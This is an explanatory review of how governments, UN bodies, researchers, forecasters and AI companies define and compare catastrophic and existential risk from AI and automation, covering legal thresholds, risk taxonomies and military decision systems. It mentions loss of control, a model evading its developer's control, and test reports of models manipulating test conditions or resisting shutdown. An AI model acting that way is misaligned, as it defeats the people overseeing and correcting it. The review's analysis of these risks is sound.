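# How Organisations Assess Catastrophic and Existential Risk from AI and Automation

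## Who assesses these risks, and what do they count as catastrophic or existential?

An assessment of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a structured judgement about how AI could cause harm on a very large scale, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Governments, United Nations bodies, universities, foundations, forecasters and AI companies publish such assessments. Some cover AI alone, while others cover it alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and volcanic eruptions. Automation is relevant when people hand decisions or work to machines and can no longer notice or reverse the errors.

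The study of these risks is older than AI. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster office, trace it to physicists such as Einstein, Szilard and Oppenheimer, who were uneasy about the atomic bomb. Those scientists usually started with one hazard and followed its consequences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a unified field of study in 2002, instead asked which final outcomes would be worst for humanity, whatever their cause. More recently, researchers from many disciplines have studied how failures spread through connected systems such as food supply and shipping. Assessors still use all three approaches, which is a large part of why their definitions of catastrophic and existential risk differ.

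Thresholds for a catastrophe can differ by a factor of about 16 million. Under two American state laws, a "catastrophic risk" can begin at just over 50 people dead or seriously injured, while a definition common among researchers requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people at today's population.

### The assessors and their readers

Government-commissioned studies serve legislators and emergency planners. The main American example follows from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022. As now codified in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, the Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to four congressional committees within a year and then every ten years. The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for them to do the assessment. *Global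 Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the unclassified literature on AI and five other hazards, working from a list that Congress supplied. Its results are not necessarily the department's view.

International bodies write for national governments and for the agencies that coordinate disaster work between them. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, jointly sponsored *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). From a catalogue of 302 hazards, the team identified ten that could escalate worldwide, using 254 survey responses from experts, a literature review and two consultations. The *UN Global Risk Report*, based on 2024 data, grew out of a proposal the Secretary-General made in 2021.

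Academic centres write mainly for other researchers, and for governments on request. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and has since closed; Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2011. The field is small and geographically narrow. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on "existential risk" in the Scopus database up to 2024, and only 131 on "global catastrophic risk". Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the recent literature, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. Definitions based on humanity's future potential therefore come from a fairly small part of the world's population.

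Foundations address political leaders and the public. The best known in this field are the Global Challenges Foundation, founded in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014. Both also argue for policies, so their reports are likely to lead towards recommendations.

Forecasting groups supply probabilities to officials, grant-makers and others who set priorities. The main example is the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large tournament on existential risk in 2022. Forecasters need questions that a judge could later settle, so these groups tend to define these risks by strict numerical thresholds.

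AI developers assess their own models, primarily to decide whether and how to release them, and regulators increasingly require them to do so. New York requires "large frontier developers" to publish a risk framework. These are companies that train the most computationally demanding models and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must also send a state office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models.

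These groups overlap. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, wrote the UN disaster office's first study of existential risk at the office's request. It also paid for the literature review and survey behind the 2023 briefing, which two Cambridge researchers helped write. RAND uses Bostrom's work to explain the American law. Similar language about AI from several assessors therefore doesn't show that they reached their findings independently.

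### Hazard, pathway, likelihood, severity and time horizon

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an asteroid, a virus or an AI system, but it does no damage by itself. Stauffer and colleagues therefore follow disaster researchers in adding two terms. Exposure means the people and assets in the hazard's way, and vulnerability means the conditions that make them easy to harm. An empty valley has no exposure to a flood, while a city with good flood defences has high exposure but low vulnerability.

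The pathway is the chain of steps from the hazard to the harm. Sundaram and Mani take an asteroid example from Avin and colleagues, who break the pathway into three parts. First, nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid. Then the impact raises a dust cloud that spreads the damage far beyond the crater. Finally, the cloud blocks sunlight and food production fails. Drawing pathways is useful in practice because breaking the chain at any of these points would prevent the catastrophe or at least shrink it.

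AI fits this scheme less neatly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates hazard, event and consequence. In its example of weapons misuse, the hazard is a model with knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The event is someone releasing such an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin concedes that his choice of hazard is partly subjective. He could as well have picked the attacker. Choosing the model's capability directs attention to tests of models, which developers already run, and away from the laboratories, suppliers and health services further along the chain.

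Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs, and it means little without a time horizon. For natural hazards, analysts often start from a return period, the average time between events of a given size. Willis and colleagues put the annual probability (p) of a volcanic eruption of the largest class at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, a return period of about 15,000 years. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one such eruption in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T, which is about 0.2% over 30 years and about 0.67% over a century.

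Assessors use different time horizons. The American law requires an assessment of risks over the next 30 years, and RAND also had to say whether each risk would rise or fall over the next ten. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his estimates for a century. Estimates for AI can't be converted from one horizon to another using a return period (the average time between events), because no AI catastrophe has happened and the technology changes from year to year.

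Severity is the size of the harm. The simplest measure is the number of deaths, though some assessors also count damage to economies, ecosystems or institutions. RAND's study considers four kinds of consequence, including mortality. Some definitions cover only sudden harm, but Willis and colleagues deliberately include slow harm. In their example, which involves automation, people keep building AI into critical infrastructure, small harms accumulate, and civilisation eventually collapses.

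### What "existential" covers

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but can never achieve most of what they might have achieved. According to Willis and colleagues, Bostrom's examples of the latter included a misguided world government and a badly programmed superintelligence, that is, an AI far more capable than any human.

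Bostrom sorted the outcomes into four classes. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people live on but permanently lose the chance to develop into "posthumanity", his word for a condition well beyond present human abilities. A "shriek" is a posthuman future of a very narrow and undesirable kind. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. The scheme depends heavily on a particular view of a good future. A peaceful and prosperous world that could never become posthuman would count as a crunch, though many people would not regard it as a disaster.

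In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". He calls the destruction itself an existential catastrophe. Like Bostrom, he includes cases in which survivors can never rebuild civilisation. He also includes a world permanently under an oppressive totalitarian regime.

The American law is much narrower. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and does not mention lost potential. *Extinction of the Human Species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes that the term usually extends to irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but reviews only scenarios that relate to extinction because that is its subject.

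The UN disaster office (UNDRR) falls between these and has used more than one wording. Its first study, which UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* page presents as a study of AI and biotechnology, counted events as existential if they led to extinction or to "the irreversible end of development". The 2023 briefing by Stauffer and colleagues replaced the second part with "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide", and Sundaram and Mani kept that version in 2025. The two wordings differ slightly in meaning, because development could end for good in a society that has not collapsed.

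In the strictest sense, extinction means a population of zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament defined it as a fall below 5,000 people, a threshold that Willis and colleagues note in their discussion of the term. This threshold gives forecasters something definite to predict, but it counts humanity as extinct even if a few thousand people survive and might recover. Willis and colleagues also ask whether humanity would still exist if people lived on without free will, under some powerful manipulative force, but they leave the question open. To allow for such cases, they read the law's terms as covering well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths, which goes somewhat beyond the law's definition of "existential".

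### What "catastrophic" covers

Existential risks are usually defined as the most severe global catastrophic risks. How many risks count as catastrophic depends on the minimum level of harm in the definition.

The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but gives no numerical threshold. This leaves room for judgement. RAND researchers interpret the phrase as referring to the collapse of civilisation, meaning a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with mass death and the disintegration of governments.

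Researchers have preferred numbers, and have moved them upwards:

- Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the line at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic loss.
- A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation put it at 10% of the world's population.
- Kemp and colleagues proposed in 2022 at least 25% of the population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within a stated period of years or decades.

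None of these figures follows from a theory. Sundaram and Mani call the first two arbitrary. Kemp and colleagues chose theirs to distinguish unprecedented events from those that people have already lived through, and they use a separate term, "global decimation", for a loss of 10%.

A pandemic can kill more than 10 million people and still fall well short of killing 10% of humanity. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, according to Stauffer and colleagues, which puts it below the 10-million threshold on the low estimate and well above it on the high one. By their rough comparison, it fell short of the 10% threshold by a factor of about 100. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 100 million people on the highest estimate, or 5.4% of the people then alive, which is also below 10%. Sundaram and Mani place the Black Death above that threshold, saying it killed more than half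 the world's population, though historians more often give a loss of that order for Europe alone.

A threshold of 10 million deaths would cover some common diseases. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Nobody calls either a global catastrophe in this sense, so the definition must carry an unstated condition that the event is new or sudden. That condition would also exclude gradual damage from climate change.

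In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The time limit addresses a common complaint that the 10% threshold doesn't specify a period for the deaths. It also excludes slow population declines, however large.

Two broader definitions do not depend on deaths alone. Stauffer and colleagues count either a loss of at least 10% of the population or a change in humanity's future course, provided that recovery is possible. Chin counts any harm that is grave and widespread, such as the death of several million people or a severe breakdown of the world's political and social order.

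### The lower lines in AI law and company policy

Legislators who regulate AI companies use "catastrophic" for a different scale of harm. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis (September 2025) clarifies that the harm must come from a single incident. A frontier model must also contribute materially to the harm.

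New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defines catastrophic risk the same way California does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

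The number of victims is only the first test. Under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the model must also have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
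- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Even then, the definition excludes risks from information that the public could already get elsewhere in much the same form, and from the lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. A "frontier model" is one whose developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, so a smaller system falls outside the definition regardless of the harm it causes.

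OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets its threshold for severe harm between those used by states and those used by researchers. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing models and deciding on safeguards, defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

There are good reasons to set a low threshold in a statute. A legislature wants companies to report and prevent accidents long before a tenth of humanity is at stake, and a court can establish that 51 people died. But a developer's finding that its model poses a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 can't be compared with estimates in the other literature, such as a forecaster's probability of an AI "catastrophe", because they define catastrophe differently.

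### Three outcomes, tested against each definition

Suppose the following three things happened.

(a) Attackers use an AI system in a cyberattack that kills 60 people and destroys property worth $2 billion.

(b) A pandemic kills 12% of humanity, close to a billion people, within two years. Civilisation then recovers.

(c) A dictatorship takes power over the whole world with the help of AI, kills few people in doing so, and lasts for ever.

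| Definition | (a) Cyberattack | (b) Pandemic | (c) Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ord, existential | No | No, since humanity recovers | Yes |
| U.S. Code, existential | No | No | No |
| UN disaster office's first study, existential ("end of development") | No | No | Arguable |
| Stauffer and colleagues, existential ("collapse of society") | No | No | No, if society still functions |
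| Tournament, extinction (under 5,000 people) | No | No | No |
| U.S. Code, global catastrophic | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | No | Yes | Only if losses reach $10 trillion |
| Stauffer and colleagues, global catastrophic | No | Yes | Doubtful, since no recovery is possible |
| Tournament, catastrophe (over 10% in five years) | No | Yes | No |
| Kemp and colleagues, 25% | No | No | No |
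| Chin, catastrophic | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, catastrophic | Only if the AI acted without meaningful oversight or evaded control | Only if a frontier model helped to cause it in one of the listed ways | Not as such |
| OpenAI, severe harm | No | Yes, if its model caused it | Only if damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars |

The cyberattack exceeds the states' numerical threshold, but whether their laws cover it depends on how much of it people had automated. If human attackers directed the model at each step and it stayed under its user's control, none of the listed conditions applies. If the attackers gave it a target and left it to work alone, the same 60 deaths would count because the model would have acted without oversight.

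Nearly every assessor whose definition doesn't require AI to be involved would class the pandemic as a global catastrophe. None would class it as existential, because the example stipulates that humanity recovers. A real assessor could not be sure of that. Willis and colleagues observe that researchers understand recovery from a collapse poorly, and that they might not know beforehand whether the harm would be permanent. On Bostrom's or Ord's definition, the pandemic would therefore carry some existential risk at its outbreak, and any estimate of that risk would depend on a guess about recovery.

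The definitions differ most on the dictatorship, because it involves the loss of a future without the mass death that usually accompanies it. Assessors who measure severity by deaths would see little harm, while those who measure it by lost potential would rank the outcome near extinction. Ord names this case. The 2023 UN definitions almost exclude it, because it is too permanent to count as "catastrophic", which requires that recovery be possible, and too orderly to count as "existential", which requires extinction or collapse. The earlier UN wording would include it if the regime stopped human development, but might not if the regime kept building laboratories and power stations.

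The state laws miss it for a different reason. Their definition requires an incident with victims or damage. A model that stole $2 billion to finance the takeover, with nobody overseeing it, would meet the definition only because of the theft. If the regime came about through lawful acts of the federal government, the exclusion for such acts would apply. These gaps are not drafting errors, since the laws govern what companies must disclose and report about their models and did not need to describe every way a civilisation might go wrong.

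Permanence is also hard to verify. Nobody can observe that a regime will last for ever, so no judge could score a forecast of one, whereas survivors could at least in principle be counted. The tournament's thresholds are more precise because they leave out outcomes like this. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions cover them, but applying those definitions requires a judgement about centuries that have not happened. A permanent dictatorship in one country, though dreadful for the people there, would not by itself meet their definitions, because the rest of humanity would keep its prospects.

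A disagreement about ethics underlies these differences. Willis and colleagues set out the utilitarian argument, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce. If perhaps 80 trillion people could live in the future, then even a small reduction in the chance of losing that future has enormous expected value, and a permanent tyranny might waste much of that value. The political scientist Joseph Nye, however, warned of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", and other critics object that the argument draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. RAND tried to build a framework that both camps could accept, but a numerical estimate depends on which outcomes it includes. Ord's estimate of about 1 in 6 for an existential catastrophe this century includes worlds like (c), while a forecast of fewer than 5,000 survivors does not, so the two figures differ partly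 because they count different outcomes.

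## Which dangers from AI do the assessments name?

Assessors who share a definition of catastrophe can still disagree about which dangers from AI might cause one. Most publish a list of dangers, and biological weapons and cyberattacks appear on nearly every list, which makes the lists look more alike than they are. Some assessors sort dangers by what causes the harm, others by the harm itself, and others by how the cause leads to the harm. A danger with its own heading on one list may therefore fall under a broader heading on another, even when both assessors take it seriously.

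### How the lists divide the field

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, divides the field by source. Its researchers Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside named four sources of catastrophe in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023):

- malicious use, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI;
- a competitive race, in which companies or armed forces deploy unsafe systems, or hand control to them, for fear of falling behind;
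- organisational failure, in which accidents follow from human error and weak safety practices;
- rogue AI, in which people cannot control systems more capable than themselves.

One harm can have several of these sources. A model that can design pathogens might reach terrorists because they stole it, because its developer rushed it out ahead of a rival, or because an employee published it by mistake. The scheme helps an investigator ask what went wrong, but it is a poor way to count harms.

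Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department hired to study the dangers of AI, sorted them into only two categories in its 2024 report: weaponisation and loss of control. The categories differ in whether a person intends the harm. This division suits security officials, who can try to keep weapons from adversaries and unsafe systems out of use. But it has no obvious place for harm caused by neither an attacker nor a rogue system, such as when a society slowly hands its decisions to machines.

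*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a wider scientific survey that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It sorts eight risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of AI across society, cover effects on the labour market and on people's ability to make their own choices.

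This edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, partly because other bodies assess them. A risk's absence from the report is therefore not evidence that it is small. The report also uses "systemic" differently from the EU's AI Act, which applies the word to large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-assisted biological attack is a systemic risk under the Act, but the report classes it as malicious use.

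Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, compare such confusions to what psychologists call "jingle jangle" fallacies, in which people use one name for different things or different names for the same thing. To reduce the confusion, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a public database. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications.

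The team sorts risks using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it happens before or after the system is deployed. The domain taxonomy groups risks by the kind of hazard or harm, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the failures and limitations of AI systems.

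Earlier classifications covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. In these classifications, 42% of the risks are attributed to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the rest mixed or unclear. They place 62% of the risks after deployment and only 13% before it, although a model can do damage while its developer is building it.

These percentages are based on counts of entries in documents. Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity, so a subdomain that many authors mention could still be a minor danger. They excluded documents about a single kind of risk, such as specialist work on biological weapons. They have also not formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

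Chin takes six dangers and describes each by its features. The six are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He chose the first three because leading developers already test for them, and the others because each has a different combination of features and more people now regard it as credible. He asks seven questions about each danger:

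- Intent: does anyone mean to cause the harm?
- Competency: does the AI cause it by succeeding at something or by failing?
- Entity: does a human, an AI or a combination of them act?
- Polarity: does one agent cause it, or several interacting?
- Linearity: does the harm follow step by step, or through feedback loops and cascades?
- Reach: does it stay with the people involved or fall on outsiders?
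- Order: is it a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect?

Chin rates a CBRN attack as intentional, competent, human and linear. He rates geopolitical conflict as unintentional, non-linear and second-order, because the war follows from countries racing to build AI. These ratings can help in choosing remedies. For instance, checks on customers' identities may stop a deliberate attacker but won't stop a feedback loop. Some of the ratings are debatable. Chin calls the reach of a CBRN attack "internalised", which he defines as harm falling mostly on those directly involved, but most victims of a pandemic would be bystanders.

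The sixth scheme starts from older dangers and examines how AI affects each. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, developed *Converging Risks* (2026) from workshops with more than 300 people. It held the workshops with the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the work. The scheme's worst-case scenarios cover biology, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks and information, with a separate scenario for loss of control.

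### What nearly all include and what only some do

In the table below, "no category" means that the scheme has no separate heading for the danger. The source may still discuss it elsewhere.

| Danger | Center for AI Safety | Gladstone AI | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Chin | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Weaponisation | Malicious use | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | CBRN | Biological scenario; chemical has no category |
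| Cyberattack | Race (cyberwarfare) | Weaponisation | Malicious use | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Cyber offence | Cyber scenario |
| Loss of control | Rogue AI | Loss of control | Malfunction | AI pursuing its own goals | Sudden loss of control | "Fast takeoff" scenario |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Race | No category | Partly, under human autonomy | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Gradual loss of control | "Gradual disempowerment" scenario |
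| Concentration of power | Malicious use | No category | No category; a foreword mentions it | Power centralisation | No category; a brief mention of authoritarian regimes | A main risk on one view of AI's future |
| Manipulation | Malicious use | Weaponisation | Malicious use | Two subdomains of misuse | No category; a brief mention | Information scenario |
| War | Race | No category | No category | Only through weapons and competition | Geopolitical risk | Strategic instability |

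All six schemes include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Chin reports a similar list from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, which treats CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as its current area of consensus. This agreement is probably partly because a developer can test a single model for knowledge of pathogens or skill at hacking, but no comparable test would show whether a model will concentrate power in a country.

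The assessors borrow from one another in choosing and defining dangers, too. Chin chose three of his dangers from the developers' tests, and the Federation of American Scientists takes its definition of loss of control from Bengio and colleagues.

They also disagree about what kind of event a loss of control would be. Bengio and colleagues list it as a malfunction, alongside false information and faulty code. Chin rates it "competent", since the AI would cause the disaster by carrying out its plans well. Both descriptions can be true of one event, because a system can carry out its plans well while failing to do what its designers intended. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for such an event but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

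Every assessment except Chin's has a category for manipulation, and Chin includes it among the four systemic risks he cites from the EU's code of practice. Bengio and colleagues found experimental evidence that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. They described real-world manipulation with AI as documented but not yet widespread.

The remaining rows are less consistent, and assessments can use the same label for different dangers. Under human autonomy, Bengio and colleagues discuss weakened critical thinking, excessive trust in AI outputs and dependence on companion apps, which are mostly harms to individuals. Chin and the Federation use the label for a larger danger, that AI displaces people from work or from running institutions until humans no longer direct their own societies. This could happen even if people's critical thinking were unimpaired.

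"Concentration of power" also means different things in different assessments. Slattery and colleagues mean that the owners of powerful AI gain wealth and influence at others' expense. Chin mentions it briefly, in connection with surveillance that helps authoritarian regimes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which summarises a forum of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, describes a third version, between states. Participants thought that early adopters of advanced AI might gain cumulative advantages in research and decision-making, and that rivals who feared falling behind could then miscalculate.

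War appears mainly in assessments that cover competition between states or, like the Global Challenges Foundation's, military uses of AI. A race to build AI is a cause of harm rather than a harm itself, so it fits the Center for AI Safety's scheme, which sorts dangers by cause, but has no obvious place in a list of harms. In Chin's account, the race raises international tension until some minor trigger starts a war, which could happen even if AI fired no weapon and gave no one bad advice.

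Several dangers fall outside the seven rows. Chin and Slattery's team include environmental harm from data centres, which Bengio and colleagues dropped. Multi-agent risks, in which AI systems collude, fight or set off failures in one another, appeared in 7% of the classifications that Slattery's team reviewed. The welfare of AI systems appeared in 3%, or two documents. Some dangers appear rarely partly because researchers began to think about them only recently. Most of the classifications concern language models, and the team expects multi-agent risks to matter more as AI systems act more independently.

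### AI as a hazard and AI as an amplifier

When listing dangers, an assessor can treat AI as a hazard in its own right or as a risk amplifier, which makes some other hazard more likely or more severe.

The Federation of American Scientists mostly takes the second approach. It borrows a formula from national security analysis:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence covers the resulting damage. The Federation illustrates the formula with polio. The virus still exists, but vaccination greatly reduced the risk by making populations less vulnerable.

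AI can change all three factors. It may give attackers more skill, make the systems under attack more complex and opaque, and leave less time to respond. Because the factors multiply, moderate increases in each can raise the risk a lot. If AI raised each factor by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). If AI instead halved vulnerability by helping defenders, but still raised the other two factors by half, the risk would be about 1.1 times as high (1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5). These numbers are invented, and the Federation warns against taking the formula literally. Attackers adapt to defences, so changing one factor can change another.

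On this approach, AI is a "capability multiplier". The Federation's central judgement is that "AI is not currently creating entirely new categories of harm", though it adds that more capable systems may produce entirely new threats. In the nuclear field, for example, it considers AI unlikely to help terrorists build an advanced weapon soon. But AI might help them plan an attack with radioactive material, in which case access to the material would matter more than knowledge.

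Loss of control is its main exception, because the threat comes from the AI system itself rather than from a human attacker using AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short briefing for policymakers, makes the same distinction. It describes AI worsening existing dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons proliferation, then says separately that AI systems "may also present new risks" if they become far more capable than humans.

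To suggest how much harm a rogue AI could do, *Converging Risks* cites two things that copied themselves beyond human control. The NotPetya malware caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage, and COVID-19 cost the world economy more than $10 trillion. Neither could plan or respond intelligently to countermeasures, so the Federation thinks a rogue AI might do far more harm. The comparison makes uncontrolled spread easier to imagine, but it doesn't estimate how likely a rogue AI is.

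Whether assessors treat AI as a separate hazard or as an amplifier of human threats depends partly on what they expect AI to become. The Federation describes three views. The "mirage" view is that AI is overhyped and the main dangers are fraud, waste and premature use. The "normal technology" view is that AI resembles electricity or steam power, and that people and institutions remain the actors. The "autonomous power" view is that AI systems may become actors with aims that conflict with ours. Assessors who hold the second view have little reason to treat AI as a separate hazard, but those who hold the third would think a list of amplified human threats omits the worst danger.

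In controlled tests, some models given broad goals have manipulated the test conditions or resisted shutdown. Those who expect autonomous AI regard this as early, limited evidence that a system may take harmful intermediate steps because they help it reach almost any goal. Critics reply that many of the tests used artificial settings or prompts that encouraged the behaviour. They want researchers to distinguish evidence that a model can behave this way from evidence that it is likely to do so unprompted in ordinary use.

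### Which risk gets the deaths in an AI-assisted pandemic?

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to help design a pathogen, then releases it, and 20 million people die.

Chin treats the model or the biological design tool as the hazard, so he would count the deaths under catastrophic AI risk. He accepts that nobody has credibly shown a model suggesting a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. He says AI provides "uplift", meaning that it makes steps on existing routes easier or opens them to more people. The Federation describes an amplifier in similar terms, but it would identify the group as the threat and place the deaths in the biological domain, with AI as one reason the attack succeeded.

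Bengio and colleagues would file the event under malicious use. In the MIT database, it would count as caused intentionally by a human after deployment, but its domain is less certain. It could fall under the subdomain for using AI to develop weapons or the one for AI that possesses dangerous capabilities. Slattery and colleagues allow domains to overlap, so anyone totalling deaths by subdomain could count these victims twice.

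If there were no group, and an AI system outside human control made and released the same pathogen, Chin would move the deaths from CBRN to sudden loss of control, where his example has a superintelligent AI creating bioweapons and building drones. The Federation would also attribute the deaths to AI, because the AI is the actor. The disease and the number of victims would be the same, and a public health agency might still record an engineered pandemic. In an intermediate case, where a group gave an AI agent a vague, violent aim and the agent chose a pathogen without telling them, assessors could reasonably disagree about who or what had acted.

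The same problem affects probabilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an engineered pandemic this century would be 1% without AI and is 3% with it, and that any attacker with AI available would use it.

| Method | Risk under AI | Risk under pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the hazard | 3% | 0% |
| AI is only an amplifier | 0% | 3% |
| AI gets only the increase it causes | 2% | 1% |

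All three assessors agree on the facts and on the total risk. But a reader who added the first assessor's AI figure to the second's pandemic figure would get 6%, twice the actual risk. Ranking the dangers would be just as misleading, because the choice of method alone can move AI from last place to first.

Counting only the risk that AI adds seems the fairest method. New York's law similarly excludes harm from information that the public could easily have found elsewhere. The method is difficult to apply because an assessor must estimate the risk in a world without AI, and that gets harder as laboratories adopt AI for ordinary research.

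The evidence on the size of the increase is also mixed. Chin cites a literature review that did not find that publicly available language models significantly increase biological risk, and a study that found recent models could give a motivated attacker significant guidance. He sees a clearer danger when attackers combine language models with specialised biological tools. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which experts from the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs.

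Expertise is only one barrier. The Federation still considers laboratory work, practical know-how and access to materials significant obstacles. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, and the person investigators held responsible had sophisticated equipment and the skill to use it. Chin worries that AI could let people with less equipment or skill attempt something similar.

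An assessment that starts from the pandemic draws attention to outbreak detection, vaccines and hospitals, which Chin's choice of hazard tends to leave out. These measures would also help against a natural disease or an attacker who never used AI, but they would do little to stop the same AI model from helping with a cyberattack.

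## How do the assessments treat automation?

Assessors worry about three kinds of automation. Armed forces let software advise on attacks, and may let it decide on them. Power companies, banks and trading firms let it run infrastructure and markets. Employers use it in place of workers. Each kind could lead to catastrophe through a different series of steps, and the evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the late ones. AI developers also watch for the automation of AI research, which several treat as a capability threshold (a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards).

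### Military decisions

The Global Challenges Foundation's latest risk report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, published on 15 December 2025, covers AI only in military decision-making. It also covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction and near-Earth asteroids.

The Global Challenges Foundation used to treat AI as a whole. Its 2015 report, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, listed "artificial intelligence" beside nuclear war, pandemics and nine other risks. According to The Guardian's *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* (2015), the concern was that future machines with human-level intelligence would be hard for their makers to control, although they might also help against many of the other risks. The foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) still had a general chapter on AI. The 2015 report also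 gave probabilities for individual risks, whereas the 2026 chapter on AI gives none. Because both the subject and the method have changed, comparing the editions can't show whether the foundation thinks AI has become more dangerous.

Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, wrote the 2026 chapter. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, starts from decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Her argument has roughly these steps:

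1. Armed forces adopt the systems in order to act faster than their enemies.
2. Rivals adopt them too, and each side has less time to decide.
3. Commanders rely on the recommendations instead of waiting for a detailed analysis.
4. A system makes an error, because the situation differs from its training data or because an adversary has tampered with it.
5. The other side misreads what follows, and the conflict escalates.

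The first step is already happening. Garcia reports that several countries use these systems in military operations. The fourth step has a sound technical basis, since a machine-learning system can perform well in tests and still behave unpredictably on unfamiliar or manipulated data. The fifth is Garcia's prediction that wars "might be fought and decided at algorithmic speed", with people watching an escalation they started but cannot stop. She bases this on how the systems work, not on a war that has escalated in this way.

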